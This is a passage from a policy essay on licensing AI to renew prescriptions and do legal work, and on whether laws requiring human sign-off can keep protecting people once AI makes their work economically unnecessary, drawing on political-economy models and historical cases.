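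Even so, on 20 April the medical board's eight physicians and three physician assistants wrote to the state recommending that the system be suspended immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill needs a clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep refilling without that check can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

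The state kept the pilot running, although nobody had consulted the medical board about it. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called the pilot a controlled test and pointed out that a physician was reviewing every refill. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* adds that the agreement requires Doctronic to share its performance figures with the board.

On 6 May the policy office answered the board's main argument by describing how renewals work now. In many practices, a clinician covering for a colleague clears a queue of requests with little attention to recent test results. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The office argued that requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record would hold it to a standard that other providers don't meet. It conceded that this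 was an incomplete defence, because a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot's drugs treat.

If physicians often renew prescriptions without much thought, patients lose less when software replaces them than the board suggests. But careless reviews would also weaken the pilot, which relies on physicians' reviews as its main safeguard in the first phase and its main test of whether the AI is ready for the second.

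The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical record or book a free remote appointment, without turning away those who decline. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients taking certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. Any worrying answer would send the refill request to a physician. If Doctronic adopts these changes, physicians will keep a role in the riskier renewals even in the later phases.

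The early safety results look good. Hooper Lundy reports that comparisons between the AI's decisions and those of the supervising clinicians found incidents rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". But clinicians who see the AI's decision first may defer to it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A small trial also can't rule out rare harms. If 1,250 patients each had one renewal and none suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 417 at the 95 percent confidence level, or 2,400 people per million renewals.

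### A licence for an AI company

Utah's agreement covers one company and one task for a year. The Cicero Institute, founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, wants states to grant much wider permission permanently. The latest version of its AI Clinical Services Act, 2.1, is dated 25 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's account of version 2.1 matches the full text of version 2.0, which the institute published in August, on the main provisions.

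Under the bill, a state would license companies as a new kind of health care provider. The most autonomous class could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case, although no AI provider could prescribe controlled substances. A company would get its licence as follows:

1. It applies with proof of malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. The state has 30 days to check that the application is complete.
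2. The state then has 90 days to grant or refuse the licence, or 120 if the plan needs a full research-ethics review.
3. If the state misses the deadline, the company can obtain a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. This automatic licence lasts for 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first.
4. New companies normally spend two years in a regulatory sandbox. To leave it with a full licence, a company must perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

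Any limits the state set on a company's area or patient numbers during the sandbox period wouldn't apply to patients who consent, have a physician's referral or attestation, and meet one of several criteria, such as living in an area short of health professionals. The bill would cap damages for sandbox companies, but the cap wouldn't protect a grossly negligent company.

Restricting an AI provider would be harder than licensing one. The governor would appoint a nine-member advisory board and could dismiss its members at any time. The board would have four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as health technology or ethics. A rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need six votes, so the clinicians and the public member couldn't pass one without support from at least one expert. The state would also need substantial evidence of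 a risk to patients. Medical and nursing boards couldn't restrict the use of a licensed AI service.

The board's powers differ between versions. In a Cicero Institute summary, a medical board verifies a company's safety data before the company gets full access to the market. In the August text, the head of the state's licensing division makes that decision and the new board mostly gives advice, though it can block restrictions. The institute also offers states a version with no AI board.

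The Cicero Institute argues that the two-thirds rule stops professions from protecting their incomes in the name of safety. Nonalgorithmic objects that this rule, the damages cap and the insurance provisions plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies. Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit fits both the professions and the AI companies.

ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators, has posted its *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft for members to debate. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and the Iowa bill uses the same name as ALEC's draft for the new kind of provider. Neither bill passed, but ALEC's draft may still help the idea spread.

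A state licence might not be enough to let AI prescribe, because federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law". H.R. 238, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as that practitioner if a state statute authorises it to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorised the system. The Cicero bill, by contrast, has a class of licence for services that don't rely on FDA clearance. H.R. 238 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

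### Authorising a task instead of a practitioner

Nurses' and physicians' groups have mostly sought rules that keep a clinician in charge. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, the new law on clinicians' independent judgement, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Texas physicians oppose using AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing, and they took that position to the American Medical Association (AMA), as the Texas Medical Association reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

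The AMA has become a little more open to autonomous AI than its slogans suggest. A resolution its delegates adopted in June requires AI tools to work at the direction of the treating physician, but it also commits the AMA to studying how autonomous AI might be regulated and licensed, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026).

In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical work. It holds that these agents must be backed by evidence and keep performing well, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026). The framework's four questions cover what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. Nonalgorithmic quotes a footnote in which the AMA defines licensure as permission for an AI system "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", as distinct from a licence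 to practise medicine. The AMA would therefore authorise a function, such as renewing blood pressure prescriptions, whereas the Cicero bill would license a provider.

This distinction matters less for physicians' leverage than whether a physician must approve each case. If an authorised system can renew prescriptions alone, physicians can't stop renewals by refusing to sign, even though the system holds no medical licence. If regulators authorised one function at a time, physicians would still be needed for everything else. But regulators could keep adding functions, and each addition might seem too small to oppose.

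The physician Eric Bressman and colleagues propose something between the two in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). They argue that the FDA's rules for medical devices suit software with a specific purpose better than AI that can do many clinical tasks. They would license such AI roughly as states license clinicians. A system would have to pass tests and complete a period of supervised practice before working within a defined scope under continued monitoring. They favour a federal system, which would spare companies from dealing with 50 sets of rules. It would also take decisions about medical practice away from the states, and one lenient federal regulator could remove the need for physicians' approval across the country.

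| Proposal | What gets permission | Main evidence required | Must a physician approve each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah pilot | One company's renewal service | Physicians' reviews in the earlier phases | Yes in the first phase, no afterwards |
| Cicero bill | A company, as a health care provider | Performance at least equal to a prudent human provider | No, for fully autonomous services |
| H.R. 238 | An AI system, as a prescriber | FDA authorisation, plus a state statute | The bill doesn't require it |
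| AMA framework | A defined function of an AI system | Evidence of performance, before and during use | Depends on the function |
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI system, within a defined scope | Tests and supervised practice | No, once the system is licensed to work alone |

### An AI law firm

In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had approved Garfield.Law, an AI-based law firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software writes letters demanding payment, starting at £2 each, and prepares the court documents. It needs the client's approval before each step, and it is not allowed to suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. The firm must carry insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for its work. One of its founders, the lawyer Philip Young, planned to check every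 output at first and only a sample later.

The regulator licensed a firm with solicitors in it, not the software. That gives clients someone to hold responsible, but it may not keep many solicitors in work, because a few can take responsibility for a very large number of claims by checking samples. The benefits may also be uneven, since a plumber can now afford to pursue a small unpaid bill, but the customer may still have to respond without a lawyer, like the debtors Upsolve's volunteers wanted to help in New York.

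US reforms have mostly concerned who may own a law firm. Arizona has let non-lawyers own firms since 2021. Utah's Supreme Court went further in 2020, when it set up a regulatory sandbox that could admit software services with no lawyer involved. California has tightened its rules with a 2025 law that restricts its lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyer-owned firms in other states. The bills in New York and Minnesota would limit what chatbots may do in licensed fields.

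### Harm from delay and harm from error

Counts of AI's mistakes leave out people who go without medicine because they can't get an appointment. The Utah policy office cites estimates that about 22 percent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Easier renewals would prevent only some of those deaths, since people also miss medication because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

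In *Automation Rights*, the legal scholar Orly Lobel argues that lawmakers often consider giving people a right to a human decision but seldom a right to an automated one. She wants them to compare how well people and machines do a task, and to remove the human where human involvement makes the result worse. Several findings on human review support her, including the NOHARM trial, in which physicians with access to AI scored lower than many AI systems working alone. On this view, a required signature is a burden on patients, and a profession that defends it should have to show how it benefits them.

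The more of the delay the signature causes, the stronger this argument is for removing it. Doctronic's patients can already request a renewal online, and a physician approves each one. A physician who spends two minutes on each approval can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, so the approval need not cause much of a wait. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the same physician can handle only 32, and the shortage of physicians becomes a much better reason to do without the review.

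Faster renewals also need to help patients more than the extra errors harm them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ending physician review prevents 400 interruptions in treatment for every 10,000 requests but adds 20 harmful errors. Patients are better off only if more than 1 in 20 of those interruptions would have done comparable harm. Missing a few days of a cholesterol drug probably wouldn't do that much harm. Missing a few days of a blood thinner could lead to a stroke, but renewing it for a patient with undetected bleeding could also be fatal. So the drugs that are most dangerous to delay can also be the ones that most need a careful check.

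Utah's pilot could help measure both benefits and harms, because Doctronic must track how promptly patients get their drugs and whether they come to harm. The policy office acknowledges that people who choose an AI service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. Comparing them with patients of ordinary clinics could therefore mislead. Randomly assigning willing patients to renewals with or without prior physician review would give a better answer.

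Accountability is the opponents' other main concern. Nonalgorithmic points out that a state can examine and discipline a physician and ask them to explain a decision. Under the Cicero bill, the state could fine a company or take away its licence, but software would have made the decision. The bill gives patients some protection by requiring insurance and recognising a provider–patient relationship, which Doctronic's terms of service denied. An insured company may also be able to pay more than an individual physician could. But patients would lose a person with their own licence at stake and a reason to refuse when the company wants a quick approval.

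The case for licensing is strongest for a narrow, low-risk task where someone has measured the error rate and many patients would otherwise go without care. Some of Doctronic's renewals may meet that description after a larger trial. The Cicero bill goes well beyond such tasks, because it presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific safety risk supported by data. Those data may not exist for a new service until many patients have used it.

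### AI companies disagree about handing over decisions

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger transfer of authority. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. All three companies compete for customers and public trust, so these statements are weak evidence of how each would behave if human approval became expensive.

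Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

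Under Amodei's distinction, renewing a prescription is a task, so a state could license AI to do it without letting AI govern anyone. But *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control through many such decisions, each reasonable on its own. A legislature could license AI for medicine one year and for law and accounting the next without ever voting on whether people should keep the power to refuse.

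## Can a law protect people who have lost the power to defend it?

Physicians, lawyers and accountants can fight AI licences by voting, lobbying and going to court. They can also threaten to stop signing, but that threat works only while the law requires their signatures. If it becomes their main source of power, their ability to defend the requirement will depend mainly on the requirement itself.

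Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine come close to this objection in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that compares AI with oil. They expect governments and companies that depend on AI revenue to lose interest in people, much as oil-rich governments often do. They want stronger institutions but warn that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", partly because people may lose their economic value before reforms are complete. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a state tries to preserve people's economic role, companies that want to replace them have a reason to spend money on changing policy and public opinion, and each success gives them more money to spend.

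Applied to sign-off mandates, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once AI can do the work, employers and clients need people's approval only because the law requires it.
2. The law lasts, and officials enforce it, only while its supporters have enough power to defend it.
3. As people lose their economic importance, the ability to withhold a signature becomes most of the power they have left.
4. Repealing or suspending the requirement takes that ability away.
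5. A mandate therefore can't replace the power it rests on.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises justify. Signers could strike as soon as a legislature began to debate repeal, and the law would require their signatures until the repeal took effect. They might therefore be able to preserve a mandate for a long time, depending on how much its opponents would gain from repeal and whether officials enforce it during the strike.

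### When repeal pays

A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the people who want to end a mandate would gain G from doing so. Its defenders can impose a cost of L0 on them through votes, lawsuits and protests, and a further cost of Lm by withholding signatures. Withholding signatures works only if officials enforce the mandate during the dispute, which has probability p. Repeal pays if

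G > L0 + p × Lm.

With G = 10, L0 = 4 and Lm = 8, the mandate stays in place at p = 0.9, because supporters of repeal would lose 4 + 7.2 = 11.2, which is more than G. At p = 0.5 they would lose 8, which is less than G, so the mandate is repealed. The table shows the outcomes for other values of G and L0, with Lm fixed at 8.

| Situation | G | L0 | Lowest p at which the mandate holds | Cost of repeal at p = 0.9 | Result at p = 0.9 |
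|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 0.75 | 11.2 | Holds |
| AI improves | 12 | 4 | 1.00 | 11.2 | Falls |
| People lose half their other power | 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 9.2 | Falls |
| Both | 12 | 2 | None | 9.2 | Falls |
| AI improves, but people gain other power | 12 | 6 | 0.75 | 13.2 | Holds |
| People have no other power, but repeal gains little | 7 | 0 | 0.88 | 7.2 | Holds |

In the last row, the mandate survives without any outside support. But officials are unlikely to enforce a rule reliably for people who can't vote them out or take them to court. Suppose instead that p falls in proportion to L0, from 0.9 when L0 is 4 to 0.45 when L0 is 2. The cost of repeal then drops by half, from 11.2 to 2 + 0.45 × 8 = 5.6. The mandate multiplies people's other power by 2.8, so it gives them nothing if they have no other power. This version of the circularity argument is easier to defend.

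G could rise for reasons other than company profits. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that once machines are better at surgery, putting a human surgeon in charge will seem as irresponsible as letting a child operate. Lobel argues that the law should sometimes require the use of AI where it outperforms people. If AI becomes that much safer, patients will also gain from repeal, and some people who now defend the mandate may come to oppose it.

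### Suspending a mandate without repealing it

A legislature usually needs months to repeal a law, which gives signers time to organise. Officials can often suspend a rule or stop enforcing it much faster, so signers can lose the law's protection just when they need it most.

The monarchs of Belgium and Luxembourg had an entrenched legal right to sign new laws and very little other power, and neither could use that right to block a law. Every new law in Belgium requires the king's signature. In 1990 King Baudouin refused on grounds of conscience to sign a law legalising abortion. The government declared him unable to reign, the ministers signed the law in his place, and parliament restored him to the throne within two days. In Luxembourg, Grand Duke Henri announced in 2008 that he wouldn't approve a law on euthanasia, and parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his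 approval.

Governments can also suspend rules about professional work quickly. A US law from 2008 generally requires a clinician to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled substance online. The government suspended that requirement when the pandemic began in 2020 and has extended the exception several times since the emergency ended in 2023. The exception has helped many patients, but it shows that a temporary waiver can keep a rule from applying for years without a repeal. A government could treat a strike by signers as an emergency too, as South Korea did when trainee doctors walked out and it let nurses take over some of their tasks.

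Signers would therefore be safer if no one but the legislature could suspend a mandate, and even the legislature could not do so during a labour dispute. But patients would suffer if a real emergency happened during a strike.

### Why powerful people sometimes bind themselves

Governments sometimes accept limits they could have avoided. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) explain this using royal debt. A king who can break any promise has trouble borrowing, because lenders doubt he will repay them. England's early Stuart kings resorted to forced loans and repaid them late. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could not change its agreements without the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people. Lenders became much more willing to lend, and government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years.

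Economic historians disagree about how much 1688 changed. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarises the objections that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution and that interest rates on government debt didn't improve sharply after it. But North and Weingast's more general claim doesn't depend on 1688 having been a turning point. They argue that a constitution must be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have a reason to keep the bargain after making it.

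Medieval kings often had a reason to keep their promises to lenders, because they expected to borrow again. But North and Weingast describe how some kings seized their lenders' wealth after finding another, usually more plentiful, source of money. Edward I of England did this to the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did it to the Templars, a religious order, in similar circumstances. AI offers hospitals and governments another source of professional work. They would have a reason to keep the sign-off requirement if human review still caught errors or reassured the public, but not if they needed people only because the law required it.

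*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution and a promise of money wasn't credible. Elites could stop paying once the danger had passed, but the vote let poorer people set taxes themselves. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927.

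In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a serious threat of revolution arises each year with probability q. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's payment is worth 1 and that people value each future year at 90 percent of the year before. A payment that continues forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the elite pays only in years when people threaten revolt, and they are threatening it now, its promise of payment is worth 1 + 9q. That is 8.2 if q = 0.8, but only 1.9 if q = 0.1. If people think a revolution is worth 5, they will accept the promise in the first case but not in the second, where the elite has to offer them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction, so the general reasoning is more reliable than the exact conditions.

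Like people with a low q, workers who expect AI to weaken them have leverage now but may not have it again. They should therefore prefer lasting power, such as votes or ownership, to a pay rise that their employer can later reverse. A sign-off mandate may last longer than a pay rise, but it doesn't give signers a say in whether it continues.

Even the vote may not be permanent. The franchise model assumes that elites can't take it back, but Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) drop that assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. In their model, democracy can give the elite a reason to mount a coup because democracies redistribute more.

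### Constitutions and treaties

Supporters of a mandate could try to entrench it, making it harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet people's basic needs. A constitution could likewise require human approval for certain decisions.

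But entrenchment protects only a law's text. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited US states from denying people the vote because of their race. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South, white officials used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep them from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, although nobody had repealed the amendment. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black voters. It reasoned that it had little practical power to enforce such an order and that Black residents should seek help from the state or from Congress and the president, although they couldn't vote for these politicians.

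The Fifteenth Amendment did later give Congress the constitutional basis for the Voting Rights Act of 1965, after Black Americans had built power through migration to northern states, boycotts and mass protest. An entrenched sign-off mandate that officials had stopped enforcing might similarly help people who had gained power in some other way.

This history also weakens a common reply to worries about disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They can today, but Black Louisianans had a constitutional right to vote and within a few years could no longer use it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "a dangerous misconception" to believe that today's law and politics will be able to cope with AI.

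Treaties could reduce the pressure on each country to drop its mandate in order to attract companies. They can also delay repeal, but a government can usually withdraw. An international convention required Britain to set minimum wages in trades where workers were poorly organised and badly paid. Britain gave notice of withdrawal in 1985, and in 1993 Parliament abolished nearly all the councils that set those wages.

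### Vetoes and rivals

A mandate is also harder to repeal if several bodies can block the change, such as two legislative chambers, a governor and a court. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) revises North and Weingast's account, arguing that having more bodies with a veto can make a government's promises more credible, depending on the interests of the parties involved. A medical board with a veto would protect the requirement for a physician's signature only as long as its members wanted to.

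Vetoes protect whatever the law already is. If a state licensed AI companies first, the same vetoes would make it hard to take the licences away. The Cicero Institute's bill takes this approach by requiring six of nine votes to restrict what AI providers may do.

Powerful groups might instead defend a rule because each fears losing its own protection next. Guive Assadi makes this argument about property in *48* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. The other 49 US states could amend the Constitution and seize everything in Alaska, which he values at roughly a trillion dollars. He thinks one reason they don't is that each state would worry about being next. He likewise expects AI systems that own property to oppose seizing what humans own, because newer systems will eventually make them obsolete too, and they could then lose their own property.

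The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that AI systems could distinguish between AI systems that still do useful work and humans who don't. Assadi replies that any AI system might one day stop doing useful work too.

Filan's objection is stronger for required signatures than for property. If a state lets software sign prescriptions, landowners and shareholders have no reason to think it will take their assets next. Accountants might worry about losing their own signing requirement, but they would also benefit from cheaper medical care. A hospital chain built around licensed physicians would support the physicians' requirement more reliably, because it would keep out cheaper AI competitors. The chain would probably stop supporting it once it could use the same AI itself.

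### Courts and habit

Courts can uphold a mandate even when the people it benefits are weak. Rinehart cites a federal court that upheld North Carolina's rule against drone operators producing certain maps and models without a surveyor's licence. Many other laws also require people to do certain work, including a Rhode Island law requiring grocery stores to staff at least one checkout for every three self-checkouts. A company that wanted to remove people from its work might have to get several laws changed at different levels of government.

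Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but they think economic incentives outweigh it in the long run. Oil states offer evidence of both effects. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

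That suggests people should strengthen their institutions before AI becomes the main source of wealth. But oil provides only about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue, and the country still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Its success therefore doesn't show that democracy would survive in a country that didn't need them.

A sign-off requirement can also survive out of habit after the signer has lost the practical power to refuse. Every act of the British Parliament still requires the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, so nobody has needed to repeal the requirement. The requirement for a physician's signature could likewise last for centuries while everyone assumes the physician will sign.

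### People whom the law protects although nobody needs their work

Pensioners and children are the most obvious counterexamples to the idea that people lose protection once the economy no longer needs them. Employers don't need retired people, yet governments in rich countries pay them pensions and fund their medical care. The law also gives young children schooling and protects them from abuse, even though they produce nothing.

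Pensioners can still vote, and in the United States about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 or over did so in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. Working people also have reasons to support pensioners, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Assadi points out that anyone who plans to retire would be worse off under a rule that only those who work may eat, though he doesn't want to rely much on the analogy.

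Pensioners also depend on other people's work. US workers and their employers fund Social Security, the public pension programme, through payroll taxes. Drago and Laine point out that the programme faces a shortfall in 2033. Its reserves would then run out, though payroll taxes would still cover about three-quarters of benefits. If AI reduced wages, the taxes would bring in less just as more people needed support.

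Children can't vote, and their protection seems less secure than retirees'. Congress increased payments to families with children for 2021 and then let the increase lapse. It has never let Social Security lapse. By a measure that counts government benefits, child poverty rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022, although other pandemic payments also ended. Children do have parents who vote, and governments expect to need those children as workers later.

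Many countries protect even severely disabled people who have no family, mostly because other people think it right, so economic importance is not the only thing that protects people. But those who provide the protection, whether relatives, voters or others, still have power of their own. If AI made nearly everyone unnecessary, most people's relatives would be in the same position as they were, and all of them would have to hope that whoever controlled the AI cared about them.

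Oil states with similar incomes can differ widely in how their people fare. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea were each ruled by a single autocrat and had similar oil and gas income, a little over $8,000 per person a year. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that a credible threat of revolt leads rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine object that a ruler can go back to repression when the threat fades, and they expect AI to help rulers detect threats early.

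In an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett offered another counterexample. Aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and most people don't think that was bad. In Britain, the House of Lords lost its power to veto laws in 1911, but aristocrats kept their titles and much of their land. Russian aristocrats fared far worse a few years later. British aristocrats still owned wealth that the economy used, and the courts that protected their property also protected everyone else's. People who owned little and had no work to offer would have less to fall back on.

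None of these groups can stop anything by refusing to sign. They show that a law can protect the welfare of people whom nobody needs without giving them leverage.

### Using the time a mandate buys

If a mandate can't last without other support, people could use the time it gives them to build that support. Public opinion may be on their side now. In US polls in recent years, more people have generally said they are worried about AI than excited by it.

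People who worry about AI may not support required signatures, since someone who distrusts AI in general may still want a $4 prescription renewal. Broad support also doesn't guarantee a law. California legislators passed SB 903, the bill on AI in psychotherapy, almost unanimously, but the governor vetoed it. Still, people who worry about AI may listen to an argument for mandates now, while they can vote and most of them have jobs. If Duvenaud is right about how people will come to see human surgeons, that argument will become harder to make as AI improves.

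Drago and Laine want to prolong the period in which people and AI need each other, so that more people can acquire skills, businesses and shares in the AI economy. They propose tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and AI systems that each act for one person and earn that person an income. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. A public fund could own part of highly automated companies and pay citizens a share of the profits.

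AI could also help people defend their interests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI systems could alert people to proposed laws that affect them and do some of the work of taking part. It expects law to become a key way to preserve human participation when competition favours replacing people. In the model, this kind of help from AI would raise L0. But Duvenaud warns that governments may not let citizens have AI that is good at organising opposition to the government.

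Public payments would still leave citizens dependent on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Shares and land also depend on law, but many powerful owners need that law too, so Assadi's argument about rivals applies better to property than to required signatures. Widespread ownership is therefore probably a more secure source of power than a sign-off mandate, provided people acquire it before their wages fall.

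Signers may not use the time this way, because they hold the leverage and can win higher pay or job security for themselves more easily than ownership for everyone. The locomotive firemen's union protected many of its existing members but didn't secure anything comparable for the people who would otherwise have become firemen.
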